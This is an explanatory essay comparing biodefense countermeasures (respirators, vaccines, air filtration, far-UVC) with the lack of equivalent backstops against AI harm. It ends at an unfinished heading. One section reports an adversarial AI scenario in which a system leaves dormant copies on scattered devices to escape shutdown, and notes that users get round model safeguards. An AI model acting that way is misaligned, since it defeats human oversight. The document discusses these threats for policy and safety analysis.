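# Physical Countermeasures in Biodefense and the Missing Equivalent for AI

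## Defenses that work after prevention has failed

Biodefense is the protection of people, animals and crops against dangerous pathogens, whether these come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. Much of it is prevention, through treaties against biological weapons, laboratory safety rules and controls on who can buy dangerous materials. The rest, including vaccines, drugs, respirators, air filters and early-warning systems, limits the damage when prevention fails and a pathogen is loose.

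Advanced AI systems may also cause great harm, and most of the effort to make them safe likewise goes into prevention. People disagree about whether anything could do for AI what vaccines and respirators do for disease if prevention failed. The answer matters for policy, because a society with good defenses in reserve can be less strict about who builds and owns a technology than a society with none.

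### Prevention and countermeasures

A countermeasure reduces harm after an attack or accident has begun, rather than preventing it. Companies that synthesize DNA to order can help with prevention by checking each order against the genetic sequences of known pathogens and refusing suspicious ones, so that an attacker never obtains a weapon. A government stockpile of vaccine is a countermeasure, because it becomes useful only after someone has released a weapon. Vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostics against biological threats are called medical countermeasures.

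In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, head of the biosecurity program at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a Soviet test of a smallpox weapon over open water in which the agent reached a fishing boat. Once the boat was in port, the authorities had to quarantine and vaccinate everyone. The outbreak went no further, which Snyder-Beattie attributed partly to luck.

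An AI developer that trains its model to refuse requests for malicious code is practicing prevention. If someone obtains the code anyway and it infects a hospital's computers, the hospital's technicians can take countermeasures, such as isolating the infected part of the network and rebuilding the machines from offline backups. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both steps in the same table as DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles. It also warns that efforts to build resilience against AI risks are so far uneven and largely untested. Most of the examples in its table come from fields with a longer history than AI.

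People may prepare a countermeasure years in advance. What makes it a countermeasure is the moment at which it acts.

### How fast an outbreak grows

The value of a countermeasure depends on how quickly the harm spreads. One measure of this is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If R is 0.8, a hundred cases lead to eighty, then sixty-four, and the outbreak ends after about 500 infections in total. An outbreak dies out when R stays below 1, so a countermeasure can stop it without blocking every transmission. Blocking a share *c* of transmissions reduces the reproduction number to (1 − *c*)R, so an outbreak with R at 3 starts to shrink once more than two thirds of transmissions are blocked.

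The doubling time, which is how long the number of infections takes to double, depends on R and on the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. For a fixed interval of *g* days, it is *g* × ln 2 / ln R. If *g* is 3, infections double every three days when R is 2 and every day and a half when R is 4. *The Four Pillars*, Snyder-Beattie's 2025 outline of a plan based on protective equipment, protected buildings, detection and medical countermeasures, uses three days as an example of fast growth. At that rate, infections double ten times in a month and grow about a thousandfold. Someone must therefore detect the pathogen by the time roughly one person in a thousand has caught it to give a month's warning before it reaches most of humanity.

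An AI incident might leave even less time to respond. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to AI systems that have escaped control, Gruetzemacher (2026) allows that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when people use an AI system to cause harm, such as by having it write convincing scam messages or plan a terrorist attack. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, counting only scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others take it seriously enough to include human extinction among the possible outcomes.

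Gruetzemacher starts from the same definition and further divides the recoverable scenarios into adversarial and accidental loss of control. In adversarial loss of control, the system works against attempts to stop it. Accidental loss of control involves no such resistance. It can happen when people come to depend on AI systems until they can no longer do without them, or when many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. The distinction affects how to respond. An automatic cut-out, like the trading halts of a stock exchange, may be enough for runaway interactions, because these stop when the connection breaks, whereas an adversarial system adapts to attempts to stop it.

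A defense against misuse may do nothing against loss of control, and vice versa. The threat of prison deters some criminals but does not protect against a system that nobody is directing. An emergency switch in a developer's data center can stop a faulty model running there, but not a copy that a criminal has downloaded and runs at home. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can withdraw all the copies afterwards.

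Some defenses work against both human misuse and AI systems acting outside human control. A respirator filters the air the same way whether a terrorist or an AI system planned a pathogen's release. Snyder-Beattie suggested to 80,000 Hours that good biological defenses might for this reason make such weapons less useful to a hostile AI system. The two kinds of threat can also overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control, which would begin as misuse and might end with no human directing the system.

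### Where a defense acts

A more exact way to sort defenses comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They break the path from an AI capability to its damage into five steps:

1. Development: someone builds the capability.
2. Diffusion: the capability becomes available to various users.
3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident.
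4. Initial harm: the use has its first harmful result.
5. Impact: further damage follows from that result.

Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending forged messages tailored to particular people. A developer builds a general-purpose model and puts it on the market. A criminal has the model write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses (impact).

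Measures that act on development or diffusion change what AI systems can do or who can get them. Bernardi and colleagues call all later measures adaptation, and they distinguish three kinds. Avoiding means making the harmful use harder or less attractive. In the example, the company hides its employees' contact details, or the state credibly threatens punishment. Defending means accepting that the messages will arrive and reducing the chance that they succeed, with staff training, warning tools and a rule that a colleague must approve access to the most sensitive files. Remedying means limiting the damage after the break-in, for example by having planted false documents among the real ones.

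Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation because control over AI development and diffusion loosens with time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Safeguards inside a model are also unreliable, since small teams with access to the weights can remove them cheaply and users can often get round them with carefully worded requests. Weights also leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did one week after Meta offered them to researchers on request. Adaptation is still difficult, and Bernardi and colleagues concede that society took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood.

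Adaptation in this sense is a wider category than countermeasures, which begin with the measures that defend. DNA screening shows the difference. Suppose a group uses an AI model to plan a biological attack, with the first infections as the initial harm and mass death as the impact. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that even with frightening instructions from a model, the attackers still have to get physical materials. Screening hinders them at that step, after the AI capability has spread but before anyone has released a pathogen. It is therefore adaptation to AI, but in biodefense it still counts as prevention.

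The table places four of them on the chain.

| Measure | Event it responds to | Where it acts | Kind of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator | Release of an airborne pathogen | Between release and infection | Defend |
| Vaccine | The same release | Before infection, or between infection and severe illness | Defend or remedy |
| Software patch | An attack on a flaw in a program | Between the attack and the break-in | Defend |
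| Shutdown | An AI system that is doing damage | Between the first damage and the wider impact | Usually remedy |

The respirator is the simplest case because it acts at one point and its wearer doesn't need to know anything about the pathogen. A vaccine protects a person who receives it in time, but a society that develops one during an epidemic has already suffered the initial harm, and the vaccine limits further harm. Software patches also depend on timing. A patch closes one route into a computer, but it doesn't remove an attacker who got in before it was installed.

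Shutdown fits the chain least well. Bernardi and colleagues designed the scheme around use, but they note that in some cases of loss of control there may be no user, so "operation" would be a better word. Switching a system off counts as defense if it happens before the system has harmed anyone, and as remedy if it happens later. The remedy is only partial, because stopping the system does not return what it has stolen or repair what it has broken. In Bernardi and colleagues' example, control is lost gradually, as companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer supervise them. The matching remedy is to remove harmful AI systems from decision-making roles, which requires a regulator more than an off switch.

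Other researchers have since tried to measure how well prepared a society is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites the causal chains of Bernardi and colleagues as a guide for choosing indicators of a country's resilience, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the approach to companies and to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Indicators like these can show where preparation is weak, but they do not test whether a given defense would hold against a capable AI system.

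### The argument that AI lacks a backstop

The most valuable countermeasure would be a physical backstop, meaning a last defense that acts on something material the attacker needs regardless of plan or skill. Biology arguably has such a backstop, and AI arguably does not.

1. Biology has defenses that work after prevention fails.
2. The best of them work because every pathogen must physically reach a body.
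3. Harm by capable AI systems has no such common step.
4. Nobody can rely on a shutdown once an AI system has spread.

Therefore AI safety must lean on prevention more than biosecurity does.

*The Four Pillars* argues that listing every dangerous type of pathogen and developing a drug or vaccine for each would not stop a determined attacker, who would find something that is not on the list or alter something that is. Soviet scientists, for example, engineered a strain of plague to resist more than 15 antibiotics. However a pathogen is altered, it still has to enter a human body before it can hurt anyone, so a barrier at the point of entry works without a list.

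In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie illustrated the advantage of physical defenses with a thought experiment. If one person is in a box and an attacker and a defender each release a substance into it, the attacker probably wins. If ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first, the defender may lose that person but can build a wall to protect the other nine. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that bacteria cannot do science to find a way around a defense. The pathogen's designer can, but after release the pathogen itself changes only by evolution.

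The clearest source for the claim that AI has no such common step is *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, a 2024 forum post by David Manheim. It compares attack surfaces, meaning all the points at which an attacker could do damage. A pathogen's attack surface is the body of its host, which changes little and which medicine studies intensively. Manheim calls AI's attack surface "near unlimited" and lists computer systems, human bodies, courts and governments, infrastructure, and the economy. One reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Another replied that no analogy is good or bad in general, and that a difference between two things matters only if it undermines the particular conclusion someone wants to draw. By that standard, the length of Manheim's list does not settle whether AI has a common step, because the targets could still have one material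 requirement in common, perhaps computing hardware or electricity.

The claim about shutdown applies mainly to loss of control. Gruetzemacher describes how an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once the restrictions ended. The few options with global reach that Vermeer examined in a 2025 study for the research organization RAND include a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a worldwide internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher still thinks engineers can build defenses on physical and mathematical limits that no system could get around, so that some otherwise unrecoverable scenarios would become extremely damaging but recoverable.

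The countermeasures may also be missing because few people have tried to build them. Gruetzemacher finds that research on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and prevention, and Bengio and colleagues describe known spending on resilience as small compared with total investment in AI. Money and time could close part of the gap if this is the reason, but they could not close it in the same way if the reason is that AI attacks have no physical step in common.

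The argument concludes with a comparison, and biosecurity does not rely on countermeasures alone. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie called prevention "Plan A", and most of his program's budget was going to it at the time. His plan for respirators and protected buildings is meant to keep people safe until medical countermeasures are ready.

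## Vaccines and treatments, and the time they take

Vaccines and drugs can end an epidemic, but when the pathogen is new, researchers have to develop them first. Until they do, people must protect themselves by other means, such as respirators and clean air.

### From a new pathogen to a vaccine

The work starts when doctors notice patients whose illness they cannot explain and a laboratory finds an unknown pathogen in their samples. The laboratory reads the pathogen's genetic sequence, and vaccine designers use it to choose an antigen, the part of the pathogen that the vaccine will show to the immune system. Developers then test the vaccine in people. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 tests doses in hundreds, and phase 3 gives thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and compares how many in each group fall ill. If a regulator authorizes the vaccine, factories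 have to make enough doses and health services have to give them to people.

COVID-19 vaccines went through these steps faster than any earlier vaccine. The table shows days since 11 January 2020, when the virus's sequence became public.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 January 2020 | Scientists everywhere can read the sequence |
| 2 | 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design |
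| 65 | 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 198 | 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech start their large final trials |
| 303 | 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works |
| 326 | 2 December | The United Kingdom authorizes the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 332 | 8 December | The first British patient outside a trial receives it |

The design took two days because scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and already knew which protein to target. Testing took most of the remaining time. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and based their final analysis on 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. Working harder does little to speed up this step, because it depends on how often participants are exposed to the virus. The companies saved time elsewhere by overlapping steps. They made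 doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and governments took on much of the financial risk.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, modeled the epidemic in 185 countries with and without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, and 19.8 million based on excess deaths (those above the normal number for the period). Such estimates depend heavily on how deadly the modelers assume the virus would have been. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), using more conservative assumptions, estimated about 2.5 million deaths prevented from 2020 to 2024.

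An effective treatment came sooner than the vaccines. On day 157, the researchers running the British RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Dexamethasone calms the patient's immune reaction rather than attacking the virus. Paxlovid, an antiviral pill that Pfizer developed specifically against the coronavirus, received US authorization only on day 711.

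### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which began in 2021 under Britain's G7 presidency, aims to do all this in less than a third of the time. Within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat, the world should have an accurate rapid test, a first treatment with emergency authorization, and an authorized vaccine ready for production at scale. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On the mission's schedule, a vaccine would have been ready by 9 May instead of 2 December.

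The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat is a temporary body that tracks progress toward the goal. Its fifth yearly review, the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), describes the target as "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines are the furthest along, but outside COVID-19 only one candidate moved into phase 3, a children's vaccine against mpox. Eighteen vaccines against H5N1 bird flu are approved in at least one country, but no treatment made specifically for it is approved or in clinical trials, so doctors rely on drugs for ordinary influenza. For Hantaan virus, which rodents carry, no product of any kind is approved or in human trials.

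Candidates get stuck partly because a phase 3 trial needs an outbreak, which may end before the trial does. Researchers stopped a trial of the drug favipiravir against Ebola because too few people were still catching the disease. Regulators can instead accept evidence from animals or a correlate of protection, a measurable immune response, such as a certain level of antibodies, that predicts whether a person will resist infection. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found no new use of either route in the past year.

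Funding is the other obstacle. In fiscal year 2024, research spending on COVID-19 fell by 18 percent, and spending on the other pathogens the secretariat was already tracking fell by 29 percent. Spending on platforms, which are reusable ways of making vaccines or drugs, rose by 21 percent. With messenger RNA (mRNA), for instance, the manufacturer changes the genetic instructions for each new pathogen and keeps the rest of the process. The US government was the largest funder of work on ten of the thirteen pathogens, so a change in US policy affects most of the field.

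Treatments have had the steepest cuts. But in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), the virologist Sharon Lewin points out that they may be the most effective defense if scientists can't develop a vaccine quickly, or at all. After four decades of research there is still no HIV vaccine, but drugs keep infected people healthy and stop them from passing on the virus.

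### Thirty-three doublings

Suppose the mission succeeds and a vaccine is ready exactly 100 days after the first infection. If infections double every three days, they double about 33 times in those 100 days. Starting from a single case, that gives about 8.6 billion infections, which is more than the number of people alive, so unchecked spread could reach the whole world before the vaccine is ready.

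No real outbreak would follow this curve to the end, because the virus would eventually run short of people to infect. That would happen late. On day 90, ten days before the vaccine is due, the model has about 1.07 billion infections, roughly an eighth of humanity, so most people are still susceptible. An epidemic with a reproduction number of 2 would eventually infect about 80 percent of an evenly mixed population. Real outbreaks also differ from the model because people mostly meet the same family, neighbors and colleagues, and because a virus takes time to reach remote places. Many outbreaks die out by chance after the first few cases.

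The largest omission is that people respond to an outbreak. In 2020 they stayed at home, closed schools and wore masks long before they had a vaccine. If such measures lengthened the doubling time from three days to six, infections would double fewer than 17 times in 100 days, and one case would lead to about 100,000 infections instead of billions.

The model is also too optimistic in two ways. It counts the 100 days from the first infection, while the mission counts them from when someone recognizes the threat. If a thousand people have caught the disease by then, ten of the 33 doublings have already happened and the other 23 take only 69 days. An authorized vaccine also doesn't protect people until factories have made it, they have received it, and their immune systems have had about two weeks to respond. A vaccine on day 100 would come too late for most people in a fast outbreak unless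 something else had slowed the spread.

### Stockpiles and their limits

For some pathogens, vaccines already exist and are stockpiled. The US Strategic National Stockpile holds smallpox vaccine, which can prevent the disease even if given a few days after exposure. For anthrax, it holds a vaccine, antibiotics for people who may have inhaled the spores, and antitoxins for those who fall ill. Because it would be unethical to infect volunteers with smallpox or inhaled anthrax to see whether a drug works, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve such products based on animal experiments and safety tests in people.

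A stockpile saves months, but only for the diseases on its list, and it costs money every year because drugs expire. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the US health department that runs the stockpile, reports in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) that the stockpile's funding has not kept pace with what it should hold. Up to thirteen newly developed products are expected to move into it by fiscal year 2029. ASPR warns that without more money, products with no other buyers may disappear, wasting what the government spent to develop them. A congressional investigation found in 2021 that nearly half of the stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to one company's anthrax vaccine.

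Lists work better against nature than against an attacker, who can choose an unlisted pathogen or alter a listed one. The Soviet Union did both. It joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which employed more than 60,000 people at its height. Plague was an obvious threat that doctors could treat with common antibiotics, so Soviet scientists made a strain that resisted them. Smallpox became more useful as a weapon after the world eradicated it, because countries stopped vaccinating and each new generation grew up without immunity, and the Soviet program kept producing it.

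It took a superpower to do this. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and a trained virologist, attempted about ten biological attacks and failed every time. A stockpile that protects against the best-known pathogens forces an attacker to attempt something harder, and most attackers have capabilities closer to the cult's than to the Soviet Union's. The stockpile gives much less protection against the few who could succeed at the harder task, and they could do the most damage.

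US planners have partly accepted this. About 65 percent of the five-year spending that ASPR says it and its partner agencies need is for defenses that work against many threats or target emerging diseases. But in the 2026 operating plan, ASPR (2026) lists only $10 million for countermeasures against "Disease X", the usual name for a still-unknown disease.

### How fast a vaccine could be

No physical law prevents a vaccine from arriving within weeks, or even days. A virus spreads exponentially, but factories can also expand production very quickly if they have the equipment and materials. Most of the 326 days went to steps that people could arrange differently. For example, regulators could approve trial plans in advance, and governments could keep production lines ready. Even phase 3 would go faster in a fast outbreak, because participants would be exposed to the virus sooner. When the International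 Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat released its review, Jimmy Rosen, head of the antiviral research initiative READDI, called preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem".

*The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) builds a national strategy on this idea. Protein language models, AI systems that generate protein sequences much as chatbots generate text, could help attackers design pathogens that no screening list contains. Feldman and Feldman therefore want the United States to be able to design a countermeasure in days and manufacture it in weeks. That would require a network of factories that could switch from ordinary to emergency production within days, a new way to authorize AI-designed treatments, and regular exercises covering every step from design to delivery. When they wrote, the government had no standing capacity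 to produce such treatments in large volumes.

Feldman and Feldman argue that the same AI tools help attackers more than defenders. A protein that works as a treatment has to bind to the right target, do no harm to the patient and be practical to manufacture, and most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these tests. Data on toxicity and on what has worked in patients would improve the odds, but they are often missing or belong to companies. An attacker has fewer conditions to satisfy, although Feldman and Feldman acknowledge that a weapon also requires a laboratory, synthetic DNA and a means of delivery. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that these practical steps are a bigger obstacle than the two researchers allow.

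Some delays are biological, because the immune system needs time to respond to a vaccine and rare side effects take time to appear. Ready-made antibodies avoid the wait for an immune response, since they work as soon as they are in the blood. In an early trial, Moderna gave volunteers mRNA carrying the instructions for an antibody against the chikungunya virus, and their cells produced it. The antibody had a half-life of 69 days, so one treatment might protect someone for months. But a virus can mutate until a given antibody no longer recognizes it, as happened with the antibody drugs doctors used early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

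Developers facing an unfamiliar pathogen would also lack the two decades of earlier research that let Moderna choose its target in two days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, has suggested 200 or 300 days as a more realistic goal in that case. Someone designing a pathogen to defeat vaccines would have a strong reason to make it unfamiliar. Vaccines could therefore be developed much faster, but the time saved would probably be smallest against the kind of attacker who most worries biodefense planners.

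### US programs in 2026

Three US programs, all part of ASPR, take countermeasures from development to storage. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take promising products through late trials and approval. Project BioShield buys countermeasures that have few other customers, which gives companies a reason to make them. The Strategic National Stockpile stores and replaces them. By March 2026, BARDA's support had led to 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances, up from 86 in January 2024.

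In August 2025 BARDA ended 22 mRNA projects, including an inhalable powder vaccine under development at Emory University. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections and promised to fund other kinds instead. The government valued the canceled work at $500 million, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid out, so the actual loss may be smaller. The secretariat considers mRNA unsuitable for some pathogens but important for a rapid response, citing its safety, effectiveness and speed against COVID-19. For a country that wants to make vaccines on demand, giving up work on its fastest proven method is a serious setback, even if other platforms eventually turn out better.

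The president proposed deep cuts for fiscal year 2026, but Congress gave all three programs slightly more than the year before. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* again proposes cuts for the year that began on 1 October 2026.

| Program (millions of dollars) | 2025 final | 2026 proposed | 2026 enacted | 2027 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 654 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 725 | 850 | 725 |
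| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 | 1,000 | 938 |

The 2027 budget request would cut BARDA by about $290 million. The listed reduction is $396 million, but about $105 million of that is staff costs that ASPR would move to another budget line. The stockpile's proposed budget also falls partly because salaries would move. Congress rejected similar cuts a year earlier, so the request is a poor guide to what the programs will receive. Still, repeated proposals like this make it harder for companies to plan work that takes years and depends on one customer.

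Even the enacted sums are far below what the agencies say they need. ASPR estimates that its own programs and those of three other health agencies need $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029, and it expects a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026. Keeping the three programs at their higher enacted levels would reduce the shortfall by only a little over $2 billion. Most of the gap is in BARDA's budget. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, compares the $33.2 billion sought for BARDA over three years with the $5.3 billion it would get at the proposed 2026 rate. The agencies did not weigh these estimates against other demands on public money, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a plan Congress is likely to fund.

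## Masks, clean air and far-ultraviolet light

Respirators, air filters, germicidal light and disinfecting vapors work against a new virus on the day it appears. Biosecurity researchers call such defenses pathogen-agnostic because they work without anyone knowing which pathogen is present. None of them cures the sick or makes anyone immune, so an outbreak could return as soon as people stopped using them.

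Masks, clean air and far-ultraviolet light make up the first two parts of the plan in *The Four Pillars*: protective equipment for people who have to go out, and protected buildings where they can take it off. Snyder-Beattie thinks a determined effort could put everything in the plan except the medical countermeasures in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

### Why the lungs come first

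People can boil water, cook food and cover their skin, but they cannot stop breathing for more than a few minutes. The lungs are also a much larger target than the eyes, with about 10,000 times the surface area, Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours. Goggles and plastic visors are easy to improvise, but a good respirator is not. History partly supports him, since wealthy countries have nearly eliminated epidemics spread by dirty water but still suffer pandemics of respiratory disease.

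HIV is an exception, because it spreads through sex and blood and still reached every wealthy country. But that took decades, and a pathogen that could spread widely before a vaccine was developed would probably have to be airborne.

### Respirators and what they cost

A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, the wearer breathes in one percent of the particles they would without the mask. *The Four Pillars* compares five types of protection and calculates their daily cost over six months of use.

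| Type | Price per unit | Cost per person per day | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5 to 10 cents | 5 to 10 cents | Under 10 |
| Disposable N95 | 50 cents to $1 | 25 to 50 cents | 10 to 100 |
| Elastomeric half-face respirator | $20 to $80 | 10 to 50 cents | 100 to 1,000 or more |
| Powered air-purifying respirator | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 | About 10,000 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 | About 1 million |

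Snyder-Beattie favors the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask whose filters last about six months. It tends to seal better than an N95. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, notes that most of the particles that get past a respirator usually leak in around its edge rather than through its filter. US workplace regulators therefore assume a protection factor of only 10 for both N95s and half-face elastomeric respirators, a cautious figure that about 19 out of 20 wearers should exceed. In a government laboratory test that simulated work, some elastomeric models averaged a protection factor of about 200.

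Many elastomeric respirators have a valve that lets the wearer's breath out unfiltered. Without the valve, the filters work in both directions. If an infected person wears a respirator with a protection factor of 100, one in a hundred of the particles they breathe out reaches the room. If the person they are talking to wears the same model, that person inhales one in a hundred of those, or one in 10,000 of the particles originally breathed out. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can exhale. If each respirator has only the factor of 10 that regulators assign, the combined factor is 100.

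Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to prevent infrastructure from collapsing. He proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or less than $17 each. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours had paid about $50 for one, which would bring the total to $1.5 billion. Patel and colleagues assume $25 each for bulk orders spread over several years, which would bring it to $750 million. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers could get the price down to $10, for example by using food-grade instead of medical-grade silicone and fitting one filter instead of two. His budget depends on at least part of that saving. Even $1.5 billion is less than one and a half times what Congress gave BARDA for 2026.

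The yearly cost depends on how long respirators keep in storage. Snyder-Beattie estimates 20 years, so a $10 respirator would cost 50 cents a year. Patel and colleagues give typical limits of five to ten years for the mask and two to five years for its filters. A $25 respirator that lasts ten years costs $2.50 a year, excluding storage and new filters.

### Cleaning the air in a room

Nobody can eat while wearing a respirator, so people also need rooms with clean air. Engineers measure air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). One eACH has the same effect as supplying one roomful of clean air every hour. The clean air mixes with the air already in the room, so after *t* hours at λ eACH, the share of microbes left is e^(−λt). One eACH removes about 63 percent in an hour, two remove 86 percent and three remove 95 percent. If an infected person keeps breathing into the room, the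 concentration settles at a steady level instead, and doubling the eACH halves that level.

A portable air cleaner blows air through a mat of fine fibers. Larger particles hit the fibers because they cannot turn with the air as it flows past, and the smallest ones drift into the fibers at random. Particles of around 0.3 micrometers are the hardest to catch, but a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter stops at least 99.97 percent of them. Dividing the clean air delivered each hour by the room's volume gives the equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). Patel and colleagues cite a cheap homemade unit, built from a box fan and ordinary filters, that delivered about 1,200 cubic meters an hour. In a classroom of 240 cubic meters, that is five eACH.

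Germicidal lamps damage microbes in the air so that they can no longer infect anyone. Conventional lamps emit ultraviolet light at about 254 nanometers, which can injure skin and eyes, so installers put them inside air ducts or aim them above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps emit at about 222 nanometers. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that little of it gets past the dead outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye, but microbes are small enough for it to pass through them. Far-UVC can therefore shine across an occupied room and treat the air between people.

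Glycol vapors are a third option, and theaters already use glycols in fog machines. Snyder-Beattie explains that the vapors dry microbes out and disrupt their membranes, but that the lungs contain far too much water for this to matter. The vapor works even when it is invisible, and ordinary humidifiers could spread it. He thinks the triethylene glycol that the United States makes for natural gas processing could treat all the country's industrial floor space and some of its homes.

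In the 1940s, researchers tested glycols in military barracks and reported up to 10,000-fold reductions in airborne microbes. Snyder-Beattie considers that close to a best case and expects about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, where air keeps moving in and out. He regards glycol vapors as very safe but would like more research on long-term exposure.

### From test chambers to care homes

Buonanno and colleagues (2020) tested far-UVC in the laboratory on two coronaviruses that cause colds. They estimated that far-UVC within the US safety limit of the time would inactivate 90 percent of airborne virus in about eight minutes, a rate of about 17 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH).

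Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested far-UVC light in a room-sized chamber. They sprayed in the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, ventilated the chamber at three air changes per hour and switched on five far-UVC lamps. The steady concentration of live bacteria fell by 98.4 percent. Since 1.6 percent remained, the total removal rate must have risen from 3 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) to 3 / 0.016, or about 187. The lamps therefore added about 184 eACH, far more than any normal ventilation system could supply.

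Chamber tests measure how well lamps disinfect air, but researchers need trials with people to find out how many infections the lamps prevent. Those trials have been disappointing so far.

In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues report a trial in four South Australian care homes. They divided each home into two similar zones and put ultraviolet appliances in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of both. For six weeks the appliances ran in one zone and stayed off in the other. After a two-week break, the zones swapped. The researchers ran seven such cycles between August 2021 and November 2023.

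Residents had 227 respiratory infections with the appliances on and 248 with them off. The infection rate was 9 percent lower with the appliances on, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 23 percent lower to 9 percent higher, so the main result was null. The researchers later added an analysis of how infections accumulated over the whole study, which showed a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 percent. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) emphasizes this reduction. It is weaker evidence than the main result, because researchers who choose an analysis after the trial has started have more chances to find one that favors the treatment.

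The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit reliably, since Shoubridge and colleagues had planned it to detect a 50 percent reduction. They put no appliances in bedrooms. If residents catch a quarter of their infections in common areas, even perfectly clean air there can prevent no more than a quarter of their infections. The appliances treated air as it circulated past them, so the result is weak evidence about far-UVC lamps that light a whole room. Michael Klompas of Harvard, who was not involved in the trial, told the trade publication Facilities Dive that he knew of no earlier randomized trial of air cleaning in nursing homes.

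A larger British trial of portable HEPA filters also found no evidence that they reduced winter respiratory infections, antibiotic use or staff absences. The trial included more than 1,100 older adults and compared 48 nursing homes that received air purifiers with 47 that did not, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*. CIDRAP stresses that purifiers have to be running properly to help. This requirement may explain part of the result, but it also means that clean air depends more on people's habits than its supporters would like.

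*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, describes a trial that directly tests far-UVC lamps in care homes against ordinary fluorescent lamps, which serve as a placebo. AI Analytics' copy of the trial's registry entry, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, lists the trial as completed in May 2025 with 550 participants. The researchers do not appear to have published results by October 2026.

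### Exposure limits and ozone

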